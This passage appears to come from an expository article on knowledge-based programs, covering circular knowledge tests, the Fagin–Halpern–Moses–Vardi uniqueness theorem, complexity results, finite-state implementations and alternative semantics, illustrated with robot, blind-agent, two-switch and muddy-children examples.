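|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | fails | 1, 2, 3 | fails |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | passes | 2, 3, 4 | passes |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | fails | 3, 4 | passes |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | fails | 4 | passes |
| 6 | 5, 6, 7 | fails | none | passes trivially |

Under the narrow protocol, the robot can cross the goal without getting a reading of 3 and reach position 5, where the reading may be 4 or 5. Neither reading guarantees that the robot is in the goal, so the test passes only when the reading is 3, and the narrow protocol implements the program.

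Under the wide protocol, the robot can pass position 2 with a reading of 1 or 2 and position 3 with a reading of 2, but every possible reading at position 4 makes it halt, so it never reaches position 5. A reading of 4 therefore occurs only at positions 3 and 4, and a reading of 5 only at position 4. The test passes for readings of 3, 4 and 5, as the wide protocol requires, so this protocol also implements the program.

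This protocol is a de facto implementation of the program because it differs from the derived protocol only at readings of 6 or more, which never occur. Halting at every reading of 3 or more gives a strict implementation with the same behavior.

Both protocols are safe. The narrow one halts only at a reading of 3, which occurs only in the goal. The wide one cannot halt before position 2, because the reading at positions 0 and 1 is at most 2, and it cannot let the robot get past position 4. Only the wide protocol is sure to halt, however. Under fairness, a robot that has not halted eventually reaches position 4, and there the wide protocol stops it. The narrow protocol can fail in a run like this one, where the robot moves forward in every round:

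| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The reading is always within 1 of the robot's position, but it skips 3, so under the narrow protocol the robot drives through the goal. Once the robot is past position 4, the reading can no longer be 3, so the robot never stops. With the same readings, the wide protocol halts the robot at position 3.

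A program satisfies its specification only if it does so in every system that represents it. The robot's program therefore satisfies the safety part of its task but not the liveness part, although one of its implementations satisfies both. Two engineers could both implement the program correctly, yet build one robot that always stops and another that sometimes does not. The same ambiguity applies to any procedure that searches for an implementation, including training.

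### How halting creates the knowledge to halt

A thermometer that reads 3 knows more about the room if we remove the runs in which the room gets hot. The limit on the temperature came from outside the thermometer, but the robot removes runs by its own behavior. If it halts at readings of 4 and 5, it eliminates every run that continues past position 4. Those were the only runs in which a reading of 4 or 5 occurred outside the goal, so without them the robot knows at these readings that it is in the goal, and this knowledge justifies halting earlier.

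Halting at a reading of 4 or 5 works only if the robot halts at both. Suppose it halts at readings of 3 and 4 but not 5. At position 4 the reading may be 5, so the robot can move on to position 5. The reading there may be 4, so a reading of 4 no longer guarantees that the robot is in the goal. Halting at readings of 3 and 5 but not 4 fails in the same way, because the robot can leave position 4 with a reading of 4 and then get a reading of 5 at position 5.

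This argument also shows that there are no other implementations, except ones that differ only in states that never occur. The test always passes at a reading of 3 and always fails at readings of 2 or less, since these occur at positions 0 and 1, before the robot can have reached the goal. The robot must halt at both 4 and 5 or at neither. Readings of 6 or more never occur in the goal, so the test fails whenever one occurs.

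Both implementations remain if the local state includes an extra bit recording whether the robot has halted, but adding a clock leaves only the wide protocol.

### More reachable states, less knowledge

Adding points to a system can only enlarge the set of points that an agent cannot tell apart from a given point. The agent may lose knowledge of a fact about the world, because the fact may fail at a new point, but it cannot gain such knowledge at any of the old points. De Haan, Hesselink and Renardel de Lavalette (2003) summarize this in *Knowledge-Based Asynchronous Programming* as "More traces implies less knowledge", where a trace is the initial part of a run.

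Having less knowledge can let an agent reach fewer states or more, depending on whether the action that requires the knowledge leads to new states or prevents them. If the blind agent can reach x = 1, it does not know that x is not 1, so it cannot reach x = 3. If the robot can reach position 5, it lacks the knowledge that a reading of 4 or 5 would otherwise give. It therefore does not halt at these readings, and can reach position 5 and every position beyond it.

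The fixed-point equation is hard to solve in general because the function from systems to systems that a knowledge-based program defines need not be monotone. Such a function is monotone if enlarging the input system never removes runs from the output system. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a monotone function of this kind has a smallest and a largest fixed point, so a solution always exists and these two are natural choices. In the blind agent's table, monotonicity fails because the set {0} produces {0, 1, 3}, while the larger set {0, 1, 3} produces only {0}.

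De Haan and colleagues give examples with two agents that share no clock and may let any amount of time pass between actions. Each agent sees only its own switch. In one example, both switches start on, and each agent may turn its switch off if it knows that the other switch is on. If neither agent ever acts, both switches stay on and both agents know it, so both may act. If both may act, neither knows that the other switch is on, so neither may act. The program therefore has only two solutions. In one, only the first agent may turn its switch off, and in the other, only the second may. Neither solution contains the other, so there is no smallest or largest one.

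In another of their examples, the first agent's switch starts off and the second agent's starts on. The first agent may turn its switch on if it knows that the second switch is on. The second agent may turn its switch off if it considers it possible that the first switch is on. This program has no solution, as we can see by following the consequences of any assumption:

- If the first agent may act, the second has to consider it possible that the first switch is on, so the second may act.
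- If the second may act, the first does not know that the second switch is on, so the first may not act.
- If the first may not act, its switch stays off in every run, so the second may not act.
- If the second may not act, its switch stays on in every run, so the first may act, and the sequence starts again.

The agents in both examples have perfect recall, so it does not prevent the problem. Neither example has a test about the future.

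In each program above that has two solutions or none, the dependence forms a single loop, and we can predict the result by counting the steps at which one possibility rules out another. An even count gives two solutions because each assumption confirms itself, and an odd count gives none because each assumption implies its own negation. The blind agent's loop has two such steps, since reaching 1 rules out 3 and reaching 3 rules out 1. The robot's loop has zero, since getting past position 4 only makes it possible to get past position 4. Both programs therefore have two solutions. The two-switch example with no solution has one such step, because the second agent's action rules out the first agent's, while the first agent's makes the second's possible. The "never" program for setting a bit has the shortest loop with an odd count. Larger programs may contain many interacting loops, and then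 this count is not enough.

### Sanders's objection and Halpern's reply

Removing initial states can also make new runs reachable, as it did for the program "if K(x = 0), add 1 to y". Beverly Sanders raised this as an objection to knowledge-based programs in 1991. She wrote, in a passage Halpern quotes in his 2000 reply, that a program may lose safety and liveness properties when its initial conditions are strengthened, "violating one of the most intuitive and fundamental properties of standard programs". A designer who has proved a standard program correct for a broad set of initial states does not have to repeat the proof on learning that only some of them can occur, but may have to do so for a knowledge-based program.

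Halpern replies that the objection depends on what it means for a program to satisfy a specification given an initial condition, such as "y starts at 0". He distinguishes two meanings:

- The program satisfies the specification in every context whose initial states all meet the condition, including contexts that contain only a few of those states.
- The program satisfies it in the one context that contains all the initial states that meet the condition. Halpern calls this maximal satisfaction, and it is the meaning that Sanders used.

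For standard programs and properties of single runs, the two meanings agree. They differ for the program with x and y. It maximally satisfies "y is never 1" given only that y starts at 0, but not given that x starts at 0 as well, since the agent then knows the value of x and acts. Under the every-context meaning, the program does not satisfy "y is never 1" even given the weaker condition, because we also have to check the context in which x must start at 0, so strengthening the condition loses nothing. Under maximal satisfaction, strengthening the condition can also lose a liveness property. If the test is "you do not know that x = 0", y eventually reaches 1 under the weaker condition, but not under the stronger one.

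Under the every-context meaning, knowledge-based programs are monotone, but this follows directly from the definition, since a stronger condition leaves fewer contexts to check. It does not save the designer any work unless the designer can prove a property for all the contexts at once. Halpern argues that well-designed knowledge tests often make this possible, because their purpose is to ensure that an agent acts only when it knows that acting is safe. For example, whatever the robot knows is true, so a robot that halts only when it knows it is in the goal never halts outside it, in any system that represents the program. For liveness, he says, the problem typically reduces to showing that the agent eventually obtains the knowledge it needs. The robot's narrow protocol fails this requirement, and the knowledge test does not help to meet it.

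Under maximal satisfaction, monotonicity does fail, and Halpern considers this "a feature, not a bug". He describes three processes connected in a line, 1 to 2 to 3, each of which stores a binary value. They should all end up with process 1's value. Once a process knows this value, it stores it and sends it to each neighbor, unless it knows that the neighbor already knows it. If all eight combinations of starting values are possible, process 1 sends its value to process 2, which passes it on to process 3. If instead processes 1 and 3 always start with the same value, and all the processes know this, then process 3 knows process 1's value from the start, so process 2 never sends it anything. The program loses the property "process 2 eventually sends a message to process 3", which only reflected a lack of information, but all three processes still end up with the right value.

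Halpern claims more generally that the properties lost in this way are either unimportant or ones that ought to be lost. His own example of the muddy children fits this claim less well. Two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether they know that they are muddy. Both answer no at first. Each child then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered yes, so both answer yes to the second question. If the father instead announces that the first child is muddy, he gives them more information. But the first child now answers yes immediately, whether or not the second is muddy, so the second child learns nothing from the answer and never finds out. As Halpern says, the same thing would happen with real children, so the formalism is not at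 fault. But the designer has still lost the property that the exercise was meant to achieve, which is that every muddy child eventually knows they are muddy.

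## When exactly one implementation is guaranteed

In the muddy children puzzle, we can work out the children's answers to the father's first question, use them to work out the answers to the second, and so on. A knowledge-based program has exactly one system if we can generate all its runs this way, one round at a time. The method fails when the result of a test depends on something that happens later, as it does in every program we have seen with two systems or none. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi found conditions that rule out such dependence.

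### Tests that depend only on the past

The history of a run through time m is its first m + 1 global states. A test depends on the past, relative to a class of systems, if whenever two systems in the class have the same histories through time m, the test has the same result in both at every point up to time m. The blind agent's test K(x ≠ 1) does not depend on the past in this sense, because x is 0 at time 0 in both solutions of the agent's program, but the test passes at time 0 in only one of them.

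*Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* shows that, without admissibility conditions, a program has at most one solution if and only if its tests depend on the past relative to some class that contains all its solutions. Suppose the tests depend on the past in this way. Any two solutions have the same initial states, so the tests have the same results at time 0, the agents have the same options in round 1, and the solutions have the same histories through time 1. The same argument applies to each later round, so the two solutions are identical. The converse is trivial because a program with at most one solution has no second solution in which a test could have a different result.

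This criterion is exact, but we can't apply it without already knowing the solutions. It also doesn't guarantee that a solution exists, since a program without one meets it automatically. To guarantee existence, we need the tests to depend on the past relative to a class that also contains every intermediate system we produce while building the runs step by step.

### Witnesses

A counterexample to Kᵢp is a point that agent i cannot tell from the present one and where p is false. A system provides witnesses for Kᵢp if, whenever agent i does not know p at time m, there is a counterexample at time m or earlier, possibly in another run. In such a system, if p says nothing about the future, the histories through time m determine the result of the test for Kᵢp, which passes exactly when they contain no counterexample.

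*Knowledge-Based Programming*, a chapter of the 1995 book *Reasoning about Knowledge*, gives an example without witnesses. An agent has no clock, and its program tests K(the time is at most 1). Suppose the agent is in the same local state at time 1 and at some later time. Then at time 1 it does not know that the time is at most 1. But the only counterexamples come after time 1, so someone building the runs one time step at a time would not have reached one yet and would wrongly let the test pass.

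We do not know the program's system in advance, so we need witnesses in every system that might arise. A context γ provides witnesses for a program Pg if every system of the form Sys(Prot(Pg, I), γ) provides witnesses for each knowledge formula in the program's tests, including nested formulas such as K_R(bit) in K_S K_R(bit). I can be any system built from global states that can occur in the context. Requiring witnesses only in the systems that represent Pg would not be enough, because a program with no such system would qualify automatically.

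Synchronous systems always provide witnesses. If an agent's local state determines the time, any point the agent cannot tell apart from the present has the same time, so a counterexample can never lie in the future. A designer can often see from the program that its systems will be synchronous. For example, they are synchronous if every agent performs exactly one action in each round and records it, since the length of the record then gives the time.

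### The theorem

The chapter's uniqueness theorem combines three conditions:

**If the tests in Pg contain no temporal operators, the context γ is nonexcluding, and γ provides witnesses for Pg, then exactly one system represents Pg in γ.**

Fagin and colleagues call a context nonexcluding if, for every protocol, each finite history that the protocol can generate continues into some admissible run of that protocol. A fair but unreliable line meets this condition because it can still deliver later messages, however many it has already lost.

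A small example shows why the theorem needs this condition. A hidden coin shows heads or tails, and an agent that sees only a clock runs the program "if K(the coin shows heads), turn on the lamp". Suppose Ψ admits only runs in which the coin shows heads or the lamp is eventually on. If the agent never turns on the lamp, Ψ admits no run with tails, so the agent knows the coin shows heads and should turn on the lamp. If the agent turns on the lamp at some time, Ψ also admits runs with tails, so the agent never knows the coin shows heads and should leave the lamp off. The program therefore has no implementation, even though the agent has a clock and the test is not about the future.

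The proof of the theorem constructs the system. Start with any system I₀, such as the set of all admissible runs that begin in G₀. Evaluate the tests in I₀, let the agents act on the results, and call the resulting system I₁. Repeat this to get I₂, I₃ and so on:

**Iₖ₊₁ = Sys(Prot(Pg, Iₖ), γ)**

From I₁ onwards, all these systems have the same histories through time 0, namely the initial states in G₀. Now suppose that, from some stage onwards, they all have the same histories through time m. Because the systems provide witnesses, these histories determine the result of every test up to time m, so the agents have the same options in round m + 1. The systems therefore have the same histories through time m + 1 from the next stage onwards. Because the context is nonexcluding, each history generated in this way belongs to an admissible run, so every counterexample we relied on remains.

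Each stage thus settles one more round. Let I_ω be the set of all runs whose histories are all settled. I_ω can be slightly too large. On a fair line, for example, every finite history in which all messages get lost is possible, but Ψ excludes the infinite run in which all messages get lost. Applying the program once more removes such runs, and the resulting system, Sys(Prot(Pg, I_ω), γ), represents Pg.

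No other system represents Pg, because any two systems that represent it have the same initial states and, by the same argument, the same histories through every later time. Each contains all the admissible runs that its protocol allows, so the two systems are identical. The program therefore has exactly one implementation in the strict sense.

In *Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments*, Gammie (2026) gives a proof, checked by the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that a knowledge-based program has exactly one implementation in the synchronous case.

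The theorem applies to the muddy children, who speak or hear something in every round and remember it. If any combination of muddy and clean foreheads is possible, and the father announces that at least one child is muddy, a child who sees k muddy foreheads answers "no" to the first k questions and "yes" to the next one. The theorem still applies if we narrow the set of initial states, but the unique system can change. For example, if everybody knows from the start that all the children are muddy, they all answer "yes" to the first question.

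### Why a clock alone is not enough

Synchrony does not guarantee an implementation if tests can concern the future. On the five-round line, the sender S has a clock, but no protocol implements the program that sends the bit unless S knows that R will eventually receive it. If the agent that can set its bit is given a clock, the "eventually" program still has two systems and the "never" program still has none.

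Banning tests about the future does not guarantee exactly one implementation either, as the examples of the blind agent and the robot show. The example of the two agents with switches shows that adding perfect recall to the ban is still not enough.

If we give the blind agent a clock, its program has exactly one solution. At time 0, the agent knows that x is 0, so both tests pass and it may set x to 1 or 3. From time 1 onwards, x is 1 in some runs and 3 in others. The agent's local state contains only the time, so it can't rule out either value. Both tests fail, and it does nothing more. The reachable values are therefore 0, 1 and 3, a set that neither of the solutions without the clock produced. Adding a clock changes what the agent knows, so it can create a new solution instead of selecting an existing one.

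### The robot with a clock

For the robot on the track, adding a clock selects one of the existing solutions. The robot starts at position 0 and moves at most one position per round, so at time 3 it cannot be beyond position 3. If its reading is 4, it also cannot be before position 3. It therefore knows that it is at position 3, inside the goal, and the program requires it to halt. The narrow protocol halts only at a reading of 3, so it no longer implements the program.

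We can find the implementation by working forward from time 0. At times 0 and 1, no reading gives the robot the knowledge it needs. The table shows what happens next.

| Time | Positions the robot can have reached | Positions if the reading is 3 | Positions if the reading is 4 | Positions if the reading is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 | none | none |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 2, 3 | 3 | none |
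| 4 | 0 to 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 4 |
| 5 and later | 0 to 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 4 |

If the robot reads 3, 4 or 5, it must be inside the goal, so it halts. A reading of 2 is always possible at position 1, so the robot does not halt on that reading. It may be at position 4 at time 4, but every possible reading there makes it halt, so it cannot be at position 5 at time 5. The last row is therefore the same as the row before it.

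Without a clock, halting at a reading of 4 was justified only if the robot also halted at a reading of 5, and vice versa. With a clock, the limit on how far the robot can have moved by time 3 or 4 justifies halting without any assumption about what it will do later. By the time this limit no longer justifies halting, the robot's earlier actions have ensured that it cannot leave the goal.

The unique implementation is to halt whenever the reading is at least 3, so the robot is sure to stop in the goal. This rule does not use the time, and it also implements the program without a clock. An engineer could therefore find the rule using a model with a clock, then build the robot without one. This would not work for the blind agent, because its behavior with a clock does not implement its program without one.

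### Unique solutions without synchrony

A system can provide the witnesses the theorem requires without being synchronous. One example is bit transmission over a fair but unreliable line, where S's local state contains only the bit and whether an acknowledgment has arrived. Until one arrives, this state is the same as at time 0. R does not have the bit at time 0, so time 0 is a counterexample whenever S does not know that R has received the bit.

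A similar argument gives a counterexample for the receiver. Suppose that R keeps sending acknowledgments until it knows that S has received one, and that R's local state contains only the bit it received. R's state has not changed since the bit arrived, when R had not yet sent an acknowledgment and so S could not have received one. The theorem therefore gives the program exactly one system, although neither agent can tell the time.

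Some programs have exactly one solution even though they do not provide witnesses. One example is the version of the blind agent's program in which the agent may set x to 1 regardless of what it knows. At time 0 the agent does not know that x is not 1, but x is 0 in every run at that time, so the only counterexamples, the points where x is 1, come later.

### Why existence and uniqueness are hard to decide

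When the theorem does not apply, a designer may have to search for solutions. Fagin and colleagues (1997) completely characterize the complexity of deciding whether a program has any system in a given finite-state context, and whether it has exactly one. Both problems are hard even for programs with a single blind agent.

The reason is that such programs can encode the satisfiability problem. An instance consists of clauses such as "p or not q", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves all instances efficiently.

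For each variable p, give x two possible values, p₁ for "p is true" and p₀ for "p is false", and give the agent these instructions:

**If K(x ≠ p₀), set x to p₁.**

**If K(x ≠ p₁), set x to p₀.**

As in the original example, every solution makes exactly one of the two values reachable, so each solution selects a truth value for p. For each clause, add one more value, c, and one more instruction. For "p or not q", the instruction is:

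**If K(x ≠ p₁) and K(x ≠ q₀) and K(x ≠ c), set x to c.**

If the assignment makes the clause true, p₁ or q₀ is reachable, so the test fails and the agent never sets x to c. If it makes the clause false, neither value is reachable, and the instruction amounts to "set x to c if you know that x is never c", which no system can satisfy. The program's solutions therefore correspond exactly to the assignments that make every clause true.

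Deciding whether a program has a solution is thus at least as hard as satisfiability, and deciding whether it has exactly one is at least as hard as proving that a set of clauses has no satisfying assignment. Given any set of clauses, we can add a variable and some further clauses so that the set gains one trivial satisfying assignment. The program built from the enlarged set then has exactly one solution only if the original clauses had no satisfying assignment.

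In *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*, Huang and van der Meyden (2016) propose a variant of knowledge-based programs, citing the complexity of finding implementations.

### How much memory the implementation needs

Synchrony guarantees that an implementation exists, but the theorem does not limit how much memory it needs. The local state of an agent with a clock and perfect recall grows in every round. Gammie gives a general construction in which the agent tracks the set of all histories compatible with its observations. The construction always works for synchronous systems, but Gammie notes that the resulting automaton generally has infinitely many states. Ron van der Meyden studied when a finite automaton is enough, assuming that the environment has finitely many states and that the tests contain no temporal operators.

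If each agent has only its current observation and the time, a finite automaton is always enough to implement the program. The set of global states that the system can be in at time m determines the results of all the tests at time m, and so determines the set for time m + 1. A finite environment has only finitely many such sets, so the sequence eventually repeats. Each agent therefore needs only a counter that eventually loops, rather than a clock that counts forever. For the blind agent with a clock, the sequence is {0}, {1, 3}, {1, 3} and so on, so one bit of memory is enough.

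A single agent with perfect recall also needs only finite memory. It can discard its log and keep only the set of states that the environment might now be in. After each observation, it works out which states could follow from those in the set and removes those that the observation rules out. If the robot's readings are 0, 1, 2 and 4, its set of possible positions is {0}, then {0, 1}, then {1, 2} and finally {3}. The set contains everything in the log that matters for the robot's present and future knowledge of its position.

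With several agents, this method can fail. To work out the possible states after the next round, agent 1 needs to know what agent 2 might do, which depends on what agent 2 knows. To track that knowledge over two rounds, agent 1 must also consider what agent 2 knows about agent 1, because agent 1's actions affect what agent 2 learns. Each further round can add another level of nested knowledge, even if the program's tests contain only one. Huang and van der Meyden note in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) that a program without temporal operators may therefore have no finite-state implementation under perfect recall, although its implementation is unique.

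Van der Meyden's general condition for a finite implementation, which Gammie restates, is that a finite structure can stand in for the infinite set of histories. There must be a map from histories to elements of the structure with these properties:

- Every element of the structure is the image of some history.
- Corresponding histories and elements agree on all basic facts.
- If an agent cannot tell two histories apart, it cannot tell their images apart.
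- If an agent cannot tell the image of a history h from some other element, that element is the image of a history that the agent cannot tell from h.

Under these conditions, every knowledge test has the same result at a history and at its image. The agent can therefore remember the set of images of the histories it considers possible, and a finite structure has only finitely many such sets.

Gammie's algorithm covers a single agent and certain systems in which agents communicate only by broadcast. A broadcast reaches everyone at once, which can stop the layers of knowledge about other agents from growing. With n muddy children, for example, there are 2ⁿ combinations of muddy and clean foreheads, and each public answer can only rule some of them out. Each child needs to remember only the remaining combinations and the foreheads it sees. A child who sees k muddy foreheads can follow the children's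 rule just by counting the father's questions up to k + 1.

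## Other ways to interpret programs with circular tests

A designer whose program has no implementation, or several, can add a clock or rewrite the tests until the uniqueness theorem applies. Some researchers have instead changed how they interpret such programs, either by replacing the fixed-point equation with a procedure that gives a result for every program or by keeping the equation and changing what the tests check.

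### Re-evaluating the tests until the result repeats

De Haan and colleagues want every knowledge-based program to have exactly one meaning, so that a designer can reason about the program directly without first finding a protocol for it. Their procedure starts with a system containing all finite sequences of states, including those the program could never produce. Agents know very little in this system because it excludes almost nothing. The results of the program's tests in this system determine which sequences the program generates, and those sequences form the next system. Repeating this step produces a series of systems.

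If the series reaches a system that generates itself, that system is the program's meaning. Otherwise the series must eventually return to an earlier system. De Haan and colleagues then start from the first system that recurs, follow the series for as long as each system is contained in the one before, and take the last of these systems as the program's meaning. Agents know more in a smaller system, so this rule gives them as much knowledge as it can before the systems stop shrinking.

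The program for two agents with switches, which has no solution, shows how this works. The first switch starts off and the second starts on. The first agent may turn its switch on if it knows that the second switch is on, and the second agent may turn its switch off if it considers it possible that the first switch is on. The table shows who may act in each system of the series.

| System | First agent may act | Second agent may act |
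|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes |

System 5 is the same as system 1, so the series repeats from there. System 2 is contained in system 1, but system 3 is not contained in system 2, so the procedure makes system 2 the program's meaning. Nothing ever happens in system 2. But the second switch is always on there, and the first agent knows this, so the program allows that agent to act. System 2 therefore does not follow the program.

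The same thing can happen when solutions exist. For the original blind agent's program, the set of reachable values alternates between {0} and {0, 1, 3}. The procedure settles on the system in which x stays at 0, although one of the program's two solutions reaches 1 and the other reaches 3. Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus observe in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* that a program with no instructions would get the same meaning.

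Self-fulfilling programs raise a different problem. Suppose both switches start off, and each agent may turn its switch on if it considers it possible that the other is on. This program has two solutions. In one, both switches stay off forever, and in the other, either agent may turn its switch on at any time. The procedure selects the second because it starts from a system in which everything is possible. Yet neither agent has a good reason to go first, since the other could not have acted before it. De Haan and colleagues call this an unexpected side effect of letting agents run at unknown speeds.

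The series can also take infinitely many steps. In one example from De Haan and colleagues, each agent has a counter that starts at 0, and every step rules out one more positive value for both counters. The counters always stay at 0 only in the limit of the series, and this limit is the program's meaning. In another example, which involves message passing, one agent raises a number and uses a shared variable to inform another. The series grows and shrinks, but after six steps it reaches a solution with the behavior De Haan and colleagues expected.

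### Bounds on what must and can happen

Knapp and colleagues object that this procedure treats contradictory and self-fulfilling programs like any others. Their alternative comes from Esterel, a programming language for embedded systems. An Esterel program can test for a signal in the same instant that it emits the signal, so it can contain the contradictory instruction "emit S if S is absent" or the self-fulfilling instruction "emit S if S is present". Berry's semantics for Esterel detects these cases by working out which signals must be present and which cannot be.

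Applied to knowledge, the method keeps two sets of states. The lower bound contains the states that the program must be able to reach, and the upper bound contains those that it might be able to reach. At the start, the lower bound contains only the initial states and the upper bound contains every state. A test Kp now has three possible results:

- It passes if p is true at every state in the upper bound that the agent cannot tell from the present one, because then no counterexample can turn up.
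- It fails if p is false at some such state in the lower bound, because that state is a definite counterexample.
- Otherwise it is undecided.

We compute the next lower bound from only the actions whose tests pass, and the next upper bound from all the actions whose tests do not fail.

One example is a blind agent that can set x to 1 whatever it knows, to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, and to 2 if it knows that x is not 3.

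| Stage | Lower bound | Upper bound | K(x ≠ 1) | K(x ≠ 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | undecided | undecided |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | fails | undecided |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | fails | passes |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | fails | passes |

At stage 0 neither test has a result, but the agent can set x to 1 without a test, so 1 enters the lower bound. The agent therefore cannot know that x is not 1, so it can never set x to 3, and 3 leaves the upper bound. The agent then knows that x is not 3, so it can set x to 2, and 2 enters the lower bound. The bounds now agree, and further steps change nothing. The bounds settle this program even though it does not provide witnesses, because the procedure can establish facts in a different order from the events in a run.

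Re-evaluation can add states at one step and remove them at the next, but a procedure that keeps a lower and an upper bound can only tighten the bounds. Raising the lower bound adds definite counterexamples, and reducing the upper bound removes possible ones, so a test that has passed or failed keeps its result. Actions in the lower bound therefore stay there, and actions removed from the upper bound never return. Because the procedure is monotone, it always reaches a pair of bounds that no longer changes. In a finite system it does so in finitely many steps, without comparing each stage with all the earlier ones to detect a repetition.

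Every solution of the program lies between the bounds at every stage. This is trivially true at the start, and it stays true because any test the bounds decide has the same result in every system between them. If the bounds meet, the program has exactly one solution. Knapp and colleagues prove that the bounds always meet for synchronous programs.

They also try the procedure on the surprise examination paradox. A teacher secretly picks a day from Monday to Friday, and will hold the exam that day only if the class does not know that morning that this is the day. The class argues that it cannot be Friday, since by then they would know, so it cannot be Thursday either, and so on back to Monday. But the bounds meet on a system where the exam can take place on any day but Friday. The backward argument fails because the program does not require an exam to take place. The teacher can still pick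 Friday, in which case there is no exam. So on Thursday morning the class cannot rule out Friday, and a Thursday exam surprises them. De Haan and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their own procedure, for a prisoner who is not supposed to know the day of his execution.

### When the bounds do not meet

Suppose we add a clause to the original blind agent's program:

**If K(x ≠ 1), set x to 3.**

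**If K(x ≠ 3), set x to 1.**

**If K(x ≠ 1 and x ≠ 2), set x to 2.**

This program has exactly one solution, in which the reachable values are 0 and 1. If 1 were not reachable, the last clause would make 2 reachable exactly if 2 is not reachable, which is impossible. So 1 must be reachable, and then the agent can never set x to 2 or 3. This is a proof by contradiction, which the bounds procedure never uses because it relies only on facts already established. At the start, the lower bound contains only 0, which is not a counterexample to any of the three tests, and the upper bound contains a possible counterexample to each, so all three tests are undecided and remain so.

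The next table compares the two procedures on five programs for a blind agent whose x starts at 0.

| The agent may set x to | Solutions | Re-evaluation gives | Final lower and upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 if K(x ≠ 1); 1 if K(x ≠ 3) | {0, 1} and {0, 3} | {0} | {0} and {0, 1, 3} |
| 1 always; 3 if K(x ≠ 1); 2 if K(x ≠ 3) | {0, 1, 2} | {0, 1, 2} | {0, 1, 2} for both |
| 3 if K(x ≠ 1); 1 if K(x ≠ 3); 2 if K(x ≠ 1 and x ≠ 2) | {0, 1} | {0} | {0} and {0, 1, 2, 3} |
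| 1 if K(x ≠ 1) | none | {0} | {0} and {0, 1} |
| 1 if it considers x = 1 possible | {0} and {0, 1} | {0, 1} | {0} and {0, 1} |

Re-evaluation misses the only solution of the program in the third row and gives the program in the fourth row a meaning it does not have. The bounds are never wrong, but if the final bounds differ, they do not show whether the program has no solution, one or several. The last two programs have the same final bounds, although one has no solution and the other has two.

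Sometimes the bounds differ only because the procedure cannot confirm a test that always passes. Suppose p is true in every state, and a blind agent may act if it knows that a second agent considers p possible. The second agent can see whether the blind agent has acted. In any actual system the test passes, because an agent always considers the present state possible. But to confirm that the second agent considers p possible after the action, the procedure needs a definitely reachable state that looks the same to that agent. The only such state is the one that the action produces, and it is not yet in the lower bound. Knapp and colleagues suggest a further check. If evaluating the program once in the ordinary way in the lower bound's system produces the upper bound's system, and evaluating it there produces the same system again, then the upper bound is a solution.

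They also mention that a designer could give every program a meaning by letting agents act only when the bounds show that the test passes. The original blind agent would then do nothing, as it does under re-evaluation.

### Asking what would happen otherwise

Neither procedure helps the sender on the line where every message takes exactly five rounds. Its program tells it to stop sending once it knows that R will eventually receive the bit, so it must send the bit if and only if R will never receive it. De Haan and colleagues exclude tests about the future, and the other procedure's bounds cannot meet because the program has no solution. Halpern and Moses conclude that the test does not express what the designer meant. The mistake is easy to make, since they report that this program appeared in a draft of *Reasoning about Knowledge* and that several months passed before they noticed the problem.

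What the designer meant is that S may stop once it knows that R will get the bit even if S sends nothing more. An obvious way to write this is:

**If K_S(if S sends nothing in this round, R will eventually receive the bit), do nothing; otherwise send the bit.**

This program has no implementation either, because "if" in logic is ordinarily read as material implication, which makes "if A then B" true whenever A is false. Suppose a protocol makes S send the bit in some round. S knows its own protocol, so it knows that "S sends nothing in this round" is false and that the implication is therefore true. The test passes, so S should not send. But if S never sends, "S sends nothing in this round" is always true and R never gets the bit, so the test fails and S should send.

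Halpern and Moses replace the material implication with a counterfactual, "if A were the case, B would be the case". They follow the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who count a counterfactual as true if B holds in the worlds closest to the actual one among those where A holds. For example, the material implication "if the match is dry, it lights when struck" is trivially true when the match is wet. The counterfactual is true only if the match would light in the closest worlds where it is dry, so it is false if the match is defective.

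To evaluate the new test, we need runs in which S does not follow its protocol. The system that the protocol generates has no such runs. For example, if the protocol makes S send in round 1, S sends in round 1 of every run in that system. Halpern and Moses therefore use a larger system, which contains every run that any protocol could generate in the context. Messages still take five rounds in these runs, but the agents may do anything.

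They then have to say which of these runs are closest. If S sends nothing in the coming round, the closest run is the actual one. If S is about to send, the closest runs are those that match the actual run up to the present, and in which S does nothing in the coming round and everybody follows the protocol again from then on. Stalnaker and Lewis give no guidance on this choice, so it is part of the model.

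### From knowledge to belief

In the larger system, agents know much less because they no longer know which protocol they are following. For example, S can no longer conclude from an acknowledgment that R has the bit, because in some runs R acknowledges a bit it has not received.

Halpern and Moses give every run a rank, which measures how unlikely it is, to restore this information. Runs of the protocol have rank 0, and all other runs have a higher rank. The simplest ranking gives all other runs rank 1, and another counts how often agents depart from the protocol. An agent believes p if p is true at all the lowest-ranked points where the agent has its current local state. After S receives an acknowledgment, those points belong to runs of the protocol, and R has the bit at each of them, so S believes that R has the bit.

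As long as everybody follows the protocol, beliefs in this sense are true, and they coincide with what the agents knew in the protocol's own system. Halpern and Moses prove that replacing K with B, for belief, in an ordinary knowledge-based program leaves its de facto implementations unchanged. Once an agent departs from the protocol, however, beliefs can be false. The sender's new program is:

**If B_S(if S sent nothing in this round, R would still eventually receive the bit), do nothing; otherwise send the bit.**

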